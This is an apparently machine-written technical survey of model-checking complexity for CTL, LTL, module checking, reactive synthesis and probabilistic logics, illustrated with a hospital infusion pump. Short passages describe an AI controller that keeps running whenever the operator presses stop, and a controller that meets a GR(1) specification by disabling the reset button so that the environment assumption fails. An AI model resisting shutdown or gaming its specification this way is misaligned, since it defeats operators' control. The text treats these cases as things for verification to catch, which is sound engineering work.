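| EF ¬EF idle | none | idle, dosing, alarm |
| ¬EF ¬EF idle | idle, dosing, alarm | none |

The starting state, idle, has the final label only in the first pump, so AG EF idle is true of the first pump and false of the second.

Checking AF idle requires the depth-first search. From alarm, the search takes alarm's transition to itself and reaches a state it hasn't finished exploring, so AF idle is false in alarm. It is also false in dosing, which can lead to alarm. Only idle is labelled with AF idle, so AG AF idle fails.

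Each pass crosses a transition at most once, so it takes time proportional to |S| + |R|, the number of states plus the number of transitions. A formula φ has at most |φ| subformulas, so the total time is O(|φ| × (|S| + |R|)). Checking AG EF idle on the pump takes five passes over three states and six transitions. In large models, the transitions can account for most of the time. If each of the ward's twenty pumps takes one of its two available transitions at every step, the 3.5 billion joint states have about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ transitions between them.

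### Why long CTL formulas are hard to check in parallel

CTL model checking is P-complete, so theorists believe that no algorithm can solve it in time polynomial in log n, even on a parallel computer with polynomially many processors. The labelling algorithm is hard to parallelize because each pass needs the labels from the previous one.

*Model Checking CTL is Almost Always Inherently Sequential* (Beyersdorff, Meier and colleagues, 2011) proves P-hardness using alternating Turing machines. At some steps, such a machine accepts if at least one possible move leads to acceptance, and at other steps it accepts only if every possible move does. With logarithmic memory, these machines solve exactly the problems in P and have only polynomially many configurations, so a model can contain one state for each configuration at each step of the computation. The formula EX AX EX AX … accept, with one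 operator per step, is then true in the starting state exactly when the machine accepts.

Few restrictions on the formula make CTL model checking easier. Beyersdorff and colleagues show that a single temporal operator is enough for P-completeness if formulas can use negation freely. Krebs, Meier and Mundhenk (2015), in *The model checking fingerprints of CTL operators*, found that EU makes the problem P-complete even without Boolean operators, much as U makes LTL checking hard without them. A parallel machine can solve the problem in O(log² n) time if the only temporal operators are EX and EF, or only AX and AG, and no negation applies to them. The invariant AG ¬(dosing ∧ alarm) belongs to this easier fragment, but AG EF idle does not, because it combines operators from both pairs.

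All these results apply when the formula is part of the input and can grow. For a fixed formula, CTL checking is NL-complete, and every problem in NL has a fast parallel algorithm. Checking AG EF idle on larger and larger models is therefore not inherently sequential. But the standard parallel method for reachability works on all pairs of states, and the ward has about 10¹⁹ pairs.

### Restricting the quantifiers to fair runs

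CTL cannot express the assumption that somebody eventually clears every alarm, so Clarke and colleagues make it part of the model. They add a list of sets of states and call a run fair if it visits each set infinitely often. The quantifier A then means "on every fair run from here", and E means "on at least one fair run from here".

They needed fairness conditions in their first experiments, which checked the alternating bit protocol. This protocol sends messages over an unreliable channel and repeats each one until an acknowledgement arrives. The model had 251 states, and all three requirements failed because the channel could lose every copy of a message forever. All three held once fairness conditions excluded such runs.

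The checker finds fair runs using strongly connected components, because every run of a finite model eventually stays inside one. A state therefore has a fair run exactly when it can reach a component that has an internal transition and contains a state from each fairness set. The checker labels these states "fair". It can then check E[p U q] as E[p U (q ∧ fair)] with the ordinary algorithm. For EG p, it deletes the states where p is false, finds the fair components of the remaining graph, and labels every state that can reach one of them within that graph.

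For the pump, let the only fairness set contain idle and dosing, so a fair run is outside alarm infinitely often. AF idle is equivalent to ¬EG ¬idle. Deleting the idle state leaves a transition from dosing to alarm and one from alarm to itself. The only component with an internal transition is alarm, which is not in the fairness set, so no fair run avoids idle. AF idle is therefore true in all three states, and AG AF idle now holds.

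Checking a CTL formula under fairness assumptions takes O(n × m × p) time, where n is the number of states or transitions, whichever is larger, m is the length of the formula and p is the number of fairness sets. With one set per pump, the ward's fairness assumptions multiply the time by at most twenty, whereas including them in an LTL formula could multiply it by 2⁸⁰.

Fairness conditions can also hide faults. The pump without a reset button has no fair run from alarm, so every formula that begins with A is trivially true there. Since no fair run enters alarm, even AG EF idle now holds in the starting state, although the real pump could get stuck in alarm forever. A careful engineer would first check AG fair with the ordinary algorithm. The check fails for this pump, which shows that the fairness assumption contradicts the model.

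### Strong and generalised fairness

In general, strong fairness needs pairs of conditions (p, q), where q must hold infinitely often if p does. Fairness sets cannot always express this. They are enough for a single pump because the set above and the strong fairness condition exclude the same runs, those that get stuck in alarm. Clarke and colleagues only sketched the extension to pairs, since they had not yet needed it.

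The search remains polynomial. If a component contains a state where p is true but none where q is true, a fair run that stays in the component must eventually stop visiting p states. The checker deletes those states and divides the rest into new components. Each deletion eliminates at least one pair for the remaining states, so the number of rounds is at most the number of pairs plus one.

Emerson and Lei allowed a fairness constraint to be any Boolean combination of "infinitely often" conditions. Laroussinie, Markey and Schnoebelen describe two versions of CTL with such constraints in *Model checking CTL+ and FCTL is hard*. In GFCTL, each path quantifier has its own constraint, which may contain further quantifiers. In FCTL, one constraint built from atomic propositions applies to the whole formula.

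This freedom makes checking harder. Suppose that in each of twenty pumps either the main sensor or the backup must eventually stop reporting faults for good. Each choice deletes different states from the graph, and there are about a million combinations of choices. Laroussinie and colleagues proved that checking FCTL and checking GFCTL are both complete for Δ₂ᵖ, correcting Emerson and Lei's claim that checking FCTL is NP-complete. Δ₂ᵖ is the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm could solve if it could also get instant answers to NP questions. It includes NP and coNP and lies within PSPACE.

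### From CTL to CTL*

Several logics between CTL and CTL* relax CTL's rule that exactly one temporal operator must follow each quantifier. Model checking for each logic in the table is complete for the class in the last column.

| Logic | What may follow A or E | Example | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTL | one temporal operator | AG EF idle | P |
| ECTL | one temporal operator, or GF or FG | A FG ¬alarm | P |
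| CTL+ | a Boolean combination of temporal operators, without nesting | A(G ¬fail₁ ∨ G ¬fail₂) | Δ₂ᵖ |
| ECTL+ | the same, with GF and FG allowed | A(GF alarm → GF idle) | Δ₂ᵖ |
| FCTL | one temporal operator, under a shared fairness constraint | AF idle, on runs where GF alarm → GF idle | Δ₂ᵖ |
| CTL* | any LTL formula | A G(alarm → F(idle ∧ X idle)) | PSPACE |

ECTL model checking stays polynomial because checking E GF alarm only requires finding a reachable strongly connected component that contains an alarm state and an internal transition. This is the same as searching for a fair run with one fairness set.

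In CTL+ and ECTL+, a single path may have to meet many conditions at once. If some path meets them all, a short one does too. Laroussinie and colleagues construct the short path by keeping one position on the original as a witness for each temporal subformula and connecting the witnesses by the shortest possible routes. Its length is at most proportional to the number of states times the length of the formula, so an algorithm can guess and check it, which puts checking a formula with one quantifier in NP. For nested quantifiers, the checker starts with the innermost, solves an NP problem for each state, stores the answers as labels and moves outwards.

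Their hardness proof uses a chain of satisfiability problems in which later problems depend on the answers to earlier ones. The variable x₁ is true if some assignment satisfies a formula F₁, x₂ is true if some assignment satisfies a formula F₂ that mentions x₁, and so on. Each path through the model gives every variable a value. If xᵢ is true, the path can include an assignment that satisfies Fᵢ. If xᵢ is false, a single path isn't enough to show that every assignment fails. The model therefore has a side route from "xᵢ is false" to "xᵢ is true", and a nested, negated quantifier requires that no suitable path starts there.

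Clarke and colleagues also check CTL* formulas from the inside out, but use an LTL algorithm at each step. They take an innermost subformula E g, where g has no quantifiers, and find the states from which some run satisfies g. They then replace E g with a new atomic proposition that is true in exactly those states, and repeat until no quantifiers remain.

The formula AG E FG ¬alarm means that from every reachable state, alarms can still stop for good. The first check labels all three pump states, because the pump can always return to idle and stay there. The second check searches for a reachable state without the label and finds none, so the formula holds.

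CTL* model checking is therefore PSPACE-complete, like LTL model checking. It is at least as hard as LTL model checking because CTL* contains LTL, and no harder because the successive checks can reuse the same memory. Kupferman and colleagues give a running time that is linear in the model and exponential in the formula, as for LTL. When quantifiers are nested, the exponential terms add up rather than multiply. For example, ten nested quantifiers, each followed by an LTL formula with five subformulas, require ten checks with about 2⁵ sets of subformulas each, whereas a single LTL formula with all fifty subformulas could require a check with 2⁵⁰ sets.

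### The factorial cost of translating CTL+ into CTL

CTL+ can express nothing that CTL cannot, so one might expect to avoid Δ₂ᵖ by translating. The difficulty is that CTL has to spell out the order of events. E(F p ∧ F q) becomes

EF(p ∧ EF q) ∨ EF(q ∧ EF p).

With n events, this translation lists every order in which they can occur, which for ten events means 3,628,800 orders. Johannsen and Lange's *CTL+ is Complete for Double Exponential Time* cites Adler and Immerman's proof that such growth is unavoidable. For some CTL+ formulas of length n, every equivalent CTL formula has length at least on the order of n!.

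A labelling algorithm can reduce this by processing identical subformulas only once. It needs just one subformula for each set of events that have already occurred, because their order does not affect what remains to happen. For the requirement that at least one of twenty sensors never fails, this is still about a million subformulas, as many as the sets of failed sensors that an LTL checker may have to track.

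### Checking a concurrent program in polynomial memory

The labelling algorithm has to store labels for the whole graph. For AG EF idle on the ward, five bits per joint state take about two gigabytes, and each further pump triples this. LTL checkers can avoid storing the graph by guessing a path. Researchers long thought CTL checkers could not avoid storing it, until Kupferman and colleagues found a way using alternating automata.

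On a tree of possible futures, an alternating automaton can send copies of itself along different branches. For EF idle it sends a copy to some successor, and for AF idle it sends one to every successor. The automaton for a CTL formula has one state per subformula, and each copy either stays at its current subformula or moves to a simpler one. While a copy stays at an E formula, at least one successor has to succeed, whereas at an A formula all of them do. Kupferman and colleagues call such automata hesitant because they switch between "some" and "every" only when they move to a simpler subformula.

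Within one level, the check is therefore a search for a single path that either satisfies the E formula or refutes the A formula. The search stores only a few states. When it needs the truth value of a simpler subformula, it starts another search, uses the answer and discards it. For a formula of length m and a model of size n, at most m searches are open at once, and the total memory is O(m log²(mn)). For AG EF idle on the ward, this is about 15,000 bits, up to a constant factor. This method saves memory by computing the same answers repeatedly, so practical tools would store at least some of them.

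For CTL*, each level contains a Büchi automaton for the LTL formula that follows a quantifier. The automaton may have exponentially many states, but a single state fits into polynomial memory, and the memory bound becomes O(m(m + log n)²). For a concurrent program, both bounds are polynomial in the size of the program and the formula.

The alternation-free µ-calculus does not have this restriction. The formula µy.(accept ∨ EX(accept ∨ AX y)), for example, describes a game in which one player picks a successor, the other picks the next, and the first player has to reach an accepting state in finitely many moves. "Some" and "every" alternate within a single level for as long as the game lasts, so no single path can show whether the formula holds. With this fixed formula, a concurrent program can encode an alternating Turing machine that uses polynomial memory. Such machines can solve every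 problem in EXPTIME, which is why this logic is harder to check on concurrent programs than CTL.

### Whether CTL's speed is a reason to prefer it

Vardi (1998) argued in *Linear vs. Branching Time* that across many verification tasks, linear time is no harder than branching time and often easier. He called CTL's computational superiority "perhaps illusory", although the usual view for years was that LTL made specifications easier to write and CTL made them easier to check. The results so far largely support him. Each problem in the table is complete for the class given.

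| Problem | LTL | CTL | CTL* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed formula, explicit graph | NL | NL | NL |
| Any formula, explicit graph | PSPACE | P | PSPACE |
| Any formula, concurrent program | PSPACE | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Satisfiability | PSPACE | EXPTIME | 2EXPTIME |

CTL has the advantage in only one row, and even there the comparison overstates it. The LTL formulas that are hard to check often have no CTL equivalent, or only a very long one, as with the twenty sensors. For a requirement that is short in both logics, such as "every alarm eventually clears", the LTL automaton has two states, so there is no exponential growth. CTL does have an advantage for a long formula with deeply nested quantifiers on an explicit graph, where checking 200 subformulas takes 200 passes.

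Other objections to CTL are unrelated to complexity. Engineers can find its formulas unintuitive, and it fits poorly with simulation, which produces one run at a time and cannot show the alternatives that a CTL formula refers to.

Defenders of branching time accept most of Vardi's comparison but draw a different conclusion. Laroussinie and colleagues describe a general method by Emerson and Lei that turns a checker for a linear-time logic into one for the corresponding branching-time logic. The new checker calls the original only polynomially many times. Applied to LTL, the method gives a checker for CTL*. A manufacturer able to check LTL can therefore also check AG EF idle, which no LTL formula expresses, without moving to a higher complexity class.

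That reply does not cover satisfiability, which Johannsen and Lange proved is 2EXPTIME-complete even for CTL+, a logic that can express no more than CTL. Testing a branching-time specification for contradictions can therefore be far harder than checking the finished model against it.

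## When the environment is free to act: module checking and synthesis

The labelling algorithm finds AG EF idle true of the pump because the graph has a transition from alarm back to idle. That transition stands for a user pressing reset, and a real user may never press it. In a closed model, like every model so far, all transitions are always available. In an open model, an environment controls some of the choices and may withhold some of its moves, and the specification has to hold whichever moves it withholds.

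*Module Checking* (Kupferman and Vardi, 1996) extends model checking to open models. A module is a graph in which each state belongs either to the system or to the environment. At a system state, every transition remains possible. At an environment state, the environment may remove transitions but must leave at least one, and it may choose differently on each visit. Each way of removing branches from the unrolled graph gives a tree that represents one possible environment. The module satisfies a formula only if the formula holds in all these trees.

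If alarm is the pump's only environment state, a user who never presses reset removes the transition to idle every time the alarm sounds. This leaves the pump without a reset button, so AG EF idle fails. Kupferman and Vardi's example is a drinks machine that lets each customer choose coffee or tea. An ordinary model checker reports that tea always remains possible, but if no customer likes tea, the machine will never serve it.

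The pump also fails the negation of AG EF idle, because another user may leave both moves open at every alarm. An open model that fails a formula therefore does not necessarily satisfy its negation.

### What changes for each logic

Module checking for LTL needs no new algorithm, because an LTL formula holds in a module exactly when it holds in the same graph treated as a closed model. Removing branches creates no new runs, and if the environment removes none, all the original runs remain. The same equivalence holds for CTL formulas that make claims only about all paths and never claim that a particular kind of path exists.

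The complexity is much higher for full CTL and CTL*. Each problem in the table is complete for the class shown, except where the table gives a running time.

| Specification | Closed model | Open model | Open model, fixed formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL | PSPACE | PSPACE | NL |
| CTL with only A | linear time | linear time | NL |
| AG EF p | linear time | linear time | P |
| Any CTL formula | linear time | EXPTIME | P |
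| Any CTL* formula | PSPACE | 2EXPTIME | P |

In the journal version, Kupferman, Vardi and Wolper (2001) stress that the increase does not apply to the commonly used CTL properties. To check AG EF idle, the algorithm computes the states from which no environment can prevent the system from reaching idle. It starts with idle, then adds a system state if at least one successor is already in the set, and an environment state only if all its successors are. For the pump, it adds dosing, which can return to idle, but not alarm, which can lead back to itself. Since the pump can reach alarm, AG EF idle fails.

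This procedure takes time linear in the size of the graph, but it alternates between "some successor" and "every successor". As with the alternation-free µ-calculus, this alternation lets a concurrent program encode an alternating Turing machine with polynomial memory. Checking even this simple property on a ward described as a list of components can therefore take exponential time, whereas the closed version needs only polynomial memory.

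### Why CTL becomes as hard as satisfiability

In Kupferman and Vardi's lower-bound proofs, the environment builds a model of a given formula by choosing which branches to remove.

If a CTL formula ψ is satisfiable and its only proposition is q, then ψ is true of some infinite tree in which every node has n successors, where n is one more than the number of E quantifiers in ψ. The shape of this tree is fixed, so only the set of nodes where q is true can vary.

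The module has n system states, each with transitions to all n, and unrolling these states produces the tree. Each system state also has a transition to its own environment state, which has one move to a state labelled q and one to a state without that label. The environment makes q true at a node by keeping the move to the labelled state, and false by removing it. The translation of ψ uses these side branches only to determine the value of q. Some environment makes the translated formula true exactly when ψ is satisfiable, so the module satisfies the negation of the translated formula exactly when ψ is unsatisfiable.

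Module checking is therefore at least as hard as satisfiability, which is EXPTIME-complete for CTL and 2EXPTIME-complete for CTL*. For CTL, an algorithm matches this lower bound, running in time polynomial in |M| × 2^O(|φ|), where |M| is the size of the module and |φ| the length of the formula. The problem stays EXPTIME-complete for CTL even if the module has a fixed size, so the formula alone can make it this hard.

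### Asking who can force an outcome

Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman introduced alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which replaces the path quantifiers A and E with quantifiers over the strategies of named players. For example, the formula ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩ F off means that the operator has a strategy that leads to shutdown whatever the other players do.

For a machine with an AI controller, ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩ F off expresses the requirement that AG EF off could not. The formula is false if the controller can carry on every time the operator presses stop. A checker can establish this with the backward search above, treating the operator's states as system states and the controller's as environment states. Checking an ATL formula on an explicit graph of turns therefore takes polynomial time, with one search per quantifier.

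ATL avoids the exponential cost of CTL module checking because players can choose new strategies at each quantifier. In module checking, a single environment has to falsify the whole formula, so the algorithm must keep the environment's choices consistent across nested quantifiers. Standard ATL also assumes that every player sees the full state, which is optimistic for an operator who has to notice that the controller is misbehaving.

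### People as the environment

Open models also help when a nondeterministic model represents people, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest. Merging all the nurses into one graph made AG EF idle true even if one nurse never presses reset. If we mark the states where people make choices as environment states, we correct this and don't need a separate graph for each nurse.

Letting the environment act freely can make the check too strict, since the environment then includes a nurse who lets an alarm sound forever. Engineers usually exclude such behaviour with an assumption, for example that staff eventually reset every alarm. If the assumption and the guarantee are both in LTL, one formula can state both, and checking stays in PSPACE.

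Assumptions take much more computation to handle when the guarantee is in CTL. Vardi (1995), in *On the complexity of modular model checking*, proved that checking a CTL guarantee under an LTL assumption is EXPSPACE-complete, even if the guarantee uses only the quantifier A. His algorithm takes time linear in the module and in the guarantee but doubly exponential in the assumption. Ignoring constants, an assumption of length 5 gives a factor of 2 to the power 2⁵, or about 4.3 billion. A long list of requirements is therefore practical to check, but a detailed LTL description of how people behave may make checking impractical.

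The extra exponential comes from checking a tree of runs instead of a single run. A Büchi automaton for "alarms eventually stop for good" has to guess when the last alarm is over. In a tree, many futures share the same past, so a guess that is right for one may be wrong for another. Following all the branches together requires an automaton that doesn't guess, and removing the guesses can make the automaton exponentially larger again.

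### Finding a controller instead of checking one

So far the controller has been part of the model, but in reactive synthesis an algorithm has to find one. The algorithm receives an LTL formula and a division of the propositions into inputs, which the environment sets, and outputs, which the controller sets. At each step the environment typically chooses first and the controller responds. The formula is realisable if some controller can make it true for every sequence of inputs.

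A satisfiable formula may be unrealisable. "Sound the alarm now exactly when the tube will be blocked at the next step" is true of many runs, but no controller can guarantee it without seeing the future. Pnueli (2006), in *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications*, recalls that early work on temporal synthesis, around 1981, equated satisfiability with realisability, which is acceptable only if the environment cooperates fully. In his example, an arbiter that shares one resource between two clients cannot guarantee to serve both, because a client that has the resource may never release it. The specification is realisable only if it assumes that clients release the resource.

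*On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module* (Pnueli and Rosner, 1989) established that LTL synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete. Pnueli attributes one exponential to translating the formula into a Büchi automaton and the other to determinizing it. The controller must choose each output before it sees later inputs, so it cannot rely on a nondeterministic automaton, whose correct choices may depend on those inputs. Deterministic Büchi automata cannot express every LTL property, so the construction uses a stronger acceptance condition, such as parity. The resulting automaton defines a game between the system and its environment, and a winning strategy for the system is a controller.

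ATL* allows any LTL formula after a strategy quantifier, so it can express the synthesis problem directly. Model checking ATL* is 2EXPTIME-complete, as is LTL synthesis. Finding a controller that satisfies an LTL formula is therefore provably harder in the worst case than checking whether a given system satisfies one, which needs only polynomial memory.

### GR(1): a fragment with a polynomial algorithm

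According to Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, the doubly exponential bound discouraged many practitioners from trying synthesis at all. They developed a fragment called generalised reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1), whose central condition has the form

(GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₘ) → (GF q₁ ∧ … ∧ GF qₙ).

If the environment makes every pᵢ true infinitely often, the system must do the same for every qⱼ. Each pᵢ and qⱼ describes a single state. A specification also gives the initial conditions and the moves each side may make, which together define the game graph.

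For the pump, the assumption could be GF ¬alarm, meaning that no alarm lasts for ever, and the guarantees could be GF idle and GF dosing. The algorithm treats the guarantees as goals to reach in turn. For each goal, it computes the states from which the controller can either make progress towards the goal or keep some assumption false for ever. The resulting controller needs only a strategy for each goal and a counter that records which goal comes next. The pump's controller starts a dose whenever the pump is idle, and after an alarm it waits for the reset.

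On an explicit graph, the algorithm takes time O(m × n × |Σ| × |T|), where |Σ| is the number of states and |T| the number of transitions. It avoids both exponentials of LTL synthesis because the specifier supplies the graph, so no formula has to be translated into an automaton and determinised. State explosion is still a problem, and for the ward, with one assumption and two guarantees per pump, the bound is about 10²⁸ steps, so a symbolic algorithm is needed. Bloem and colleagues used one to synthesise an arbiter for an industrial hardware bus.

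*Spectra* (2019), a specification language built on GR(1), covers most of the well-known patterns engineers use in LTL specifications. GR(1) cannot express several strong fairness conditions together, such as "if pump i raises alarms infinitely often, it returns to idle infinitely often" for each pump in the ward. *Fully Generalized Reactivity(1) Synthesis* (2024) keeps the safety part as a symbolic game graph but allows any LTL formula for the liveness part. This approach scales well if only a few components fall outside GR(1).

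A controller can also satisfy the implication by preventing the environment from meeting an assumption. If the pump's controller could disable the reset button, it could do so during an alarm. The alarm would then sound for ever, so the assumption GF ¬alarm would be false and the specification would be satisfied. The specifier has to rule this out separately, for example by forbidding the controller from disabling reset.

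### What synthesis tools can solve

The annual competition SYNTCOMP gives some idea of what is feasible for full LTL. Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop (2026), in *SemML 2.0*, tested four tools on the 1,585 benchmarks of the 2025 competition. All four solved 924 of them in under ten seconds, and there were 128 that no tool solved within half an hour. The tool SemML 2.0 decided whether a controller exists in 1,412 cases. It builds the parity automaton in pieces and stops as soon as the part it has built determines the winner. It uses machine learning to choose which piece to build next, and a bad choice slows the search without affecting the correctness of the answer.

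Another approach is to have a language model generate a candidate controller and a model checker test it. In *Natural Synthesis*, Schmitt, Cosler and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each specification and had it write a circuit in the hardware language Verilog or, if the specification was unrealisable, a strategy for the environment. A model checker then verified the result or returned a counterexample. GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 of 1,586 benchmarks at the first attempt and 1,467 after up to two rounds of counterexamples. The winner of the 2025 competition, ltlsynt, had solved 1,297.

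The amount of reasoning made a large difference. GPT-5.5 solved only 123 with reasoning switched off. In an earlier comparison, *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis, 2026), GPT-5 solved 229, but with less reasoning and no counterexamples, and it did not attempt unrealisable specifications.

None of this lowers the worst-case complexity. The guess replaces the computationally hard search, and the guarantee comes from LTL model checking, which is only PSPACE-complete. There is no guarantee when the checker cannot cover all cases. Schmitt and colleagues also asked the models for circuits that work for any number of clients, but checking whether a given circuit does so is undecidable. For about 36 to 38 of 57 specifications, the models produced circuits that passed every test, but the tests covered only particular numbers of clients.

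In another experiment, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro translated 57 English descriptions into temporal logic and then wrote circuits for them. On average, about 34 circuits satisfied the model's own formula, but only about 26 of these also passed the check against the human-written specification. The other eight or so were proved correct against a formula that may not have expressed the intended requirement.

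## Probabilistic logics: from linear equations to doubly exponential time

A controller synthesised from an LTL formula has to cope with every possible environment, including one in which every dose ends in an alarm. Hospital records may show that only about one dose in a hundred does. A Markov chain can represent this knowledge. It is a graph whose transitions have probabilities, which add up to 1 in each state and do not depend on what happened earlier. Suppose the pump has these:

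| From | To idle | To dosing | To alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| idle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| dosing | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 |
| alarm | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |

In 1994, Hansson and Jonsson introduced PCTL, which replaces CTL's A and E with bounds on the probability that a run satisfies a property. The formula P≤0.015 (F≤4 alarm) is true in a state if a run from that state reaches alarm within four steps with probability at most 0.015.

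A checker can use the labelling algorithm for CTL, except that it has to calculate probabilities for each P.

### Step bounds and linear equations

For F≤4 alarm, the checker works backwards from the deadline. Each row of the next table follows from the row above it.

| Steps left | Chance of an alarm from idle | Chance of an alarm from dosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
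| 3 | 0.0075 | 0.01495 |
| 4 | 0.011225 | 0.017425 |

An idle pump is equally likely to be idle or dosing at the next step. Its chance of an alarm within four steps is therefore the average of the three-step chances from those two states, 0.5 × 0.0075 + 0.5 × 0.01495 = 0.011225, so P≤0.015 (F≤4 alarm) holds. Over 1,000 steps the chance rises to about 96 per cent.

Without a deadline there is no last row to start from, so the checker solves linear equations. Let x be the probability of ever reaching alarm from idle, and y the probability from dosing. Then

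x = 0.5x + 0.5y and y = 0.99x + 0.01.

The only solution is x = y = 1. An alarm is certain in the long run, so P≤p (F alarm) fails for every p below 1. A manufacturer who wants to limit a risk that recurs with every dose must also set a time limit.

The answer changes if the pump can retire permanently. Suppose an idle pump stays idle with probability 0.49, doses with probability 0.5 and retires with probability 0.01. The first equation becomes x = 0.49x + 0.5y, and the solution is x = 1/3, so an idle pump has a 2/3 probability of retiring without raising an alarm.

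The retired state needs separate treatment because its equation is z = z, which any number satisfies. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis therefore search the graph first, assign probability 0 to every state that cannot reach the goal, and prove that the remaining equations have exactly one solution. Gaussian elimination solves n equations in about n³ operations, so PCTL checking takes polynomial time in the size of the chain.

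PCTL formulas can also be nested. P≥1 (G(alarm → P≥0.99 (F≤2 idle))) means that, almost surely, every alarm has at least a 99 per cent chance of clearing within two steps. The pump just satisfies this formula, since that probability is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99.

### Markov decision processes

In the Markov chain, a coin toss determines whether an idle pump doses. If an AI controller decides instead, the natural model is a Markov decision process. Suppose the controller can choose to wait or dose whenever the pump is idle, while the other states work as before. A strategy is a rule for choosing actions, and it can depend on the whole history.

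P≤0.015 (F≤4 alarm) now has to hold for every strategy, so the checker computes the highest probability of an alarm that any strategy can produce. A controller that doses at every opportunity fits two doses into four steps. The chance of an alarm is then 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199, which is above 0.015, so the requirement fails.

Without a deadline, the checker replaces the equation for each state with one inequality per action. For the highest probability of an alarm, the inequalities are x ≥ x for waiting, x ≥ y for dosing, and y ≥ 0.99x + 0.01. The answer is the smallest pair of non-negative numbers that satisfies all three, which is again x = y = 1.

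To find the lowest probability of an alarm, the checker first assigns 0 to every state from which some strategy can certainly avoid one. It then reverses the inequalities and looks for the largest solution. The lowest probability is 0 from idle, because the controller can wait forever, and 0.01 from dosing, because the controller can no longer avoid the risk of the current dose.

Both calculations are linear programs, which are solvable in polynomial time. Bianco and de Alfaro showed in 1995 that PCTL checking therefore stays polynomial on MDPs. For an unbounded "until", the checker can ignore strategies with memory, because some strategy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal.

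Modellers also have to decide whether to treat people's behaviour as random or nondeterministic. The probability that an alarm sounds forever is 0 if a nurse resets the pump with a fixed probability at each step, but it can be 1 if the nurse is free to choose whether to reset it. The nondeterministic models of people that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest therefore give the stricter check.

### LTL on Markov chains

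PCTL bounds the probability of one temporal operator at a time. An engineer may instead want the probability of a whole LTL formula, such as F(idle ∧ X idle), which requires two consecutive idle steps at some point. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis say that a probabilistic program satisfies an LTL formula if the formula is true with probability 1.

To check this on a Markov chain, they remove the temporal operators one at a time, starting with the innermost. For X idle, they split each pump state into two copies, one where the next state will be idle and one where it will not. An idle pump starts in either copy with probability 0.5. From the first copy it certainly stays idle, and from the second it certainly doses. They use conditional probabilities for the transitions between copies so that the enlarged chain behaves exactly like the original.

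X idle is now a label, and the formula has become F(idle ∧ label). The pump can reach the first idle copy from any of the six copies, and the chain is finite, so the pump eventually reaches it with probability 1 and the requirement holds. The requirement fails on the plain three-state graph because the pump could alternate between idle and dosing forever.

Each removal at most doubles the number of states, so the method takes time linear in the chain and exponential in the formula. Whether the probability is 1 depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their probabilities. An algorithm can recompute parts of the enlarged chain as needed instead of storing them, which puts the problem of deciding whether the probability is 1 in PSPACE. Calculating the exact probability takes time polynomial in the chain and exponential in the formula.

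| Specification | Kripke structure | Markov chain | MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTL, or PCTL on probabilistic models | polynomial time | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| LTL (with probability 1 on probabilistic models) | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Time for a fixed LTL formula | linear | linear | quadratic |

### Why a Büchi automaton's guesses cause trouble

Splitting states does not work on an MDP, because whether X idle is true may depend on an action that the controller has not chosen yet. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis therefore use automata for MDPs, but an ordinary Büchi automaton gives wrong answers.

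The formula X idle ∨ X dosing is certainly true of an idle pump. One automaton for it guesses at the first step which half will be true and then checks the guess. This works on an ordinary graph, because the checker needs only one run and can choose the guess to match it. In the Markov chain, the next state is drawn at random after the guess, so either guess is right with probability 0.5. A checker that treated the guess as a choice would therefore report 0.5 instead of 1.

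For Markov chains, the checker can fix this problem by adding the probabilities of the different guesses, provided the automaton has at most one accepting run on each input. Here the sum is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. *Linear-Time Model Checking Branching Processes* (2021) calls such automata unambiguous and reports that they lead to optimal PSPACE algorithms for LTL.

Adding the probabilities that each guess is right does not work on an MDP, because the sum can combine different strategies and the controller can follow only one. For example, if the controller chooses between waiting and dosing, it can make either guess right with probability 1, so the sum is 2.

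The classical solution, as in LTL synthesis, is to determinise the automaton into a parity or Rabin automaton, whose acceptance conditions are equally expressive. Safra's construction turns a Büchi automaton with n states into a deterministic Rabin automaton with 2^O(n log n) states, which adds the second exponential. Ignoring constants, a formula with 32 consistent sets of subformulas could need 2¹⁶⁰ states, or about 10⁴⁸.

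The product of the MDP and the deterministic automaton is another MDP. The checker searches it for accepting end components, which are groups of states where some strategy can keep the process forever and satisfy the acceptance condition with probability 1. The highest probability of satisfying the formula equals the highest probability of reaching one of these groups, and a linear program can compute this probability.

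*Complexity of Model Checking MDPs against LTL Specifications* identifies fragments of LTL whose deterministic automata are only exponentially large rather than doubly exponentially large.

### Automata that guess only finitely often

Courcoubetis and Yannakakis did not need a fully deterministic automaton. They used what is now called a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which may guess at first but is deterministic once it reaches an accepting state. For FG ¬alarm, it guesses once that the last alarm is over and rejects the run if another alarm follows.

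This is enough for deciding whether a formula holds with probability 1. The checker negates the formula and tests whether some strategy makes the negation true with positive probability. A finite number of guesses can all be right with positive probability, but if an automaton has to guess the next state at every step, and each guess is right with probability 0.5, the probability that they are all right is zero.

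Exact probabilities are harder to compute. The automaton for X idle ∨ X dosing makes only one nondeterministic choice but still gives a probability of 0.5 instead of 1. According to *From LTL and Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata* (2017), researchers long preferred Rabin automata mainly because these also give exact probabilities.

Newer translations from LTL avoid this problem by producing limit-deterministic automata that can postpone a guess until it is safe. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul et al., 2026) calls automata "good-for-MDPs" if their guesses never distort the probability on any finite MDP. These automata are often much smaller than Rabin automata, but are still doubly exponential in the worst case. *Lazy Probabilistic Model Checking without Determinisation* (2013) instead replaces full determinisation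 with simpler constructions.

### Why MDPs are provably harder

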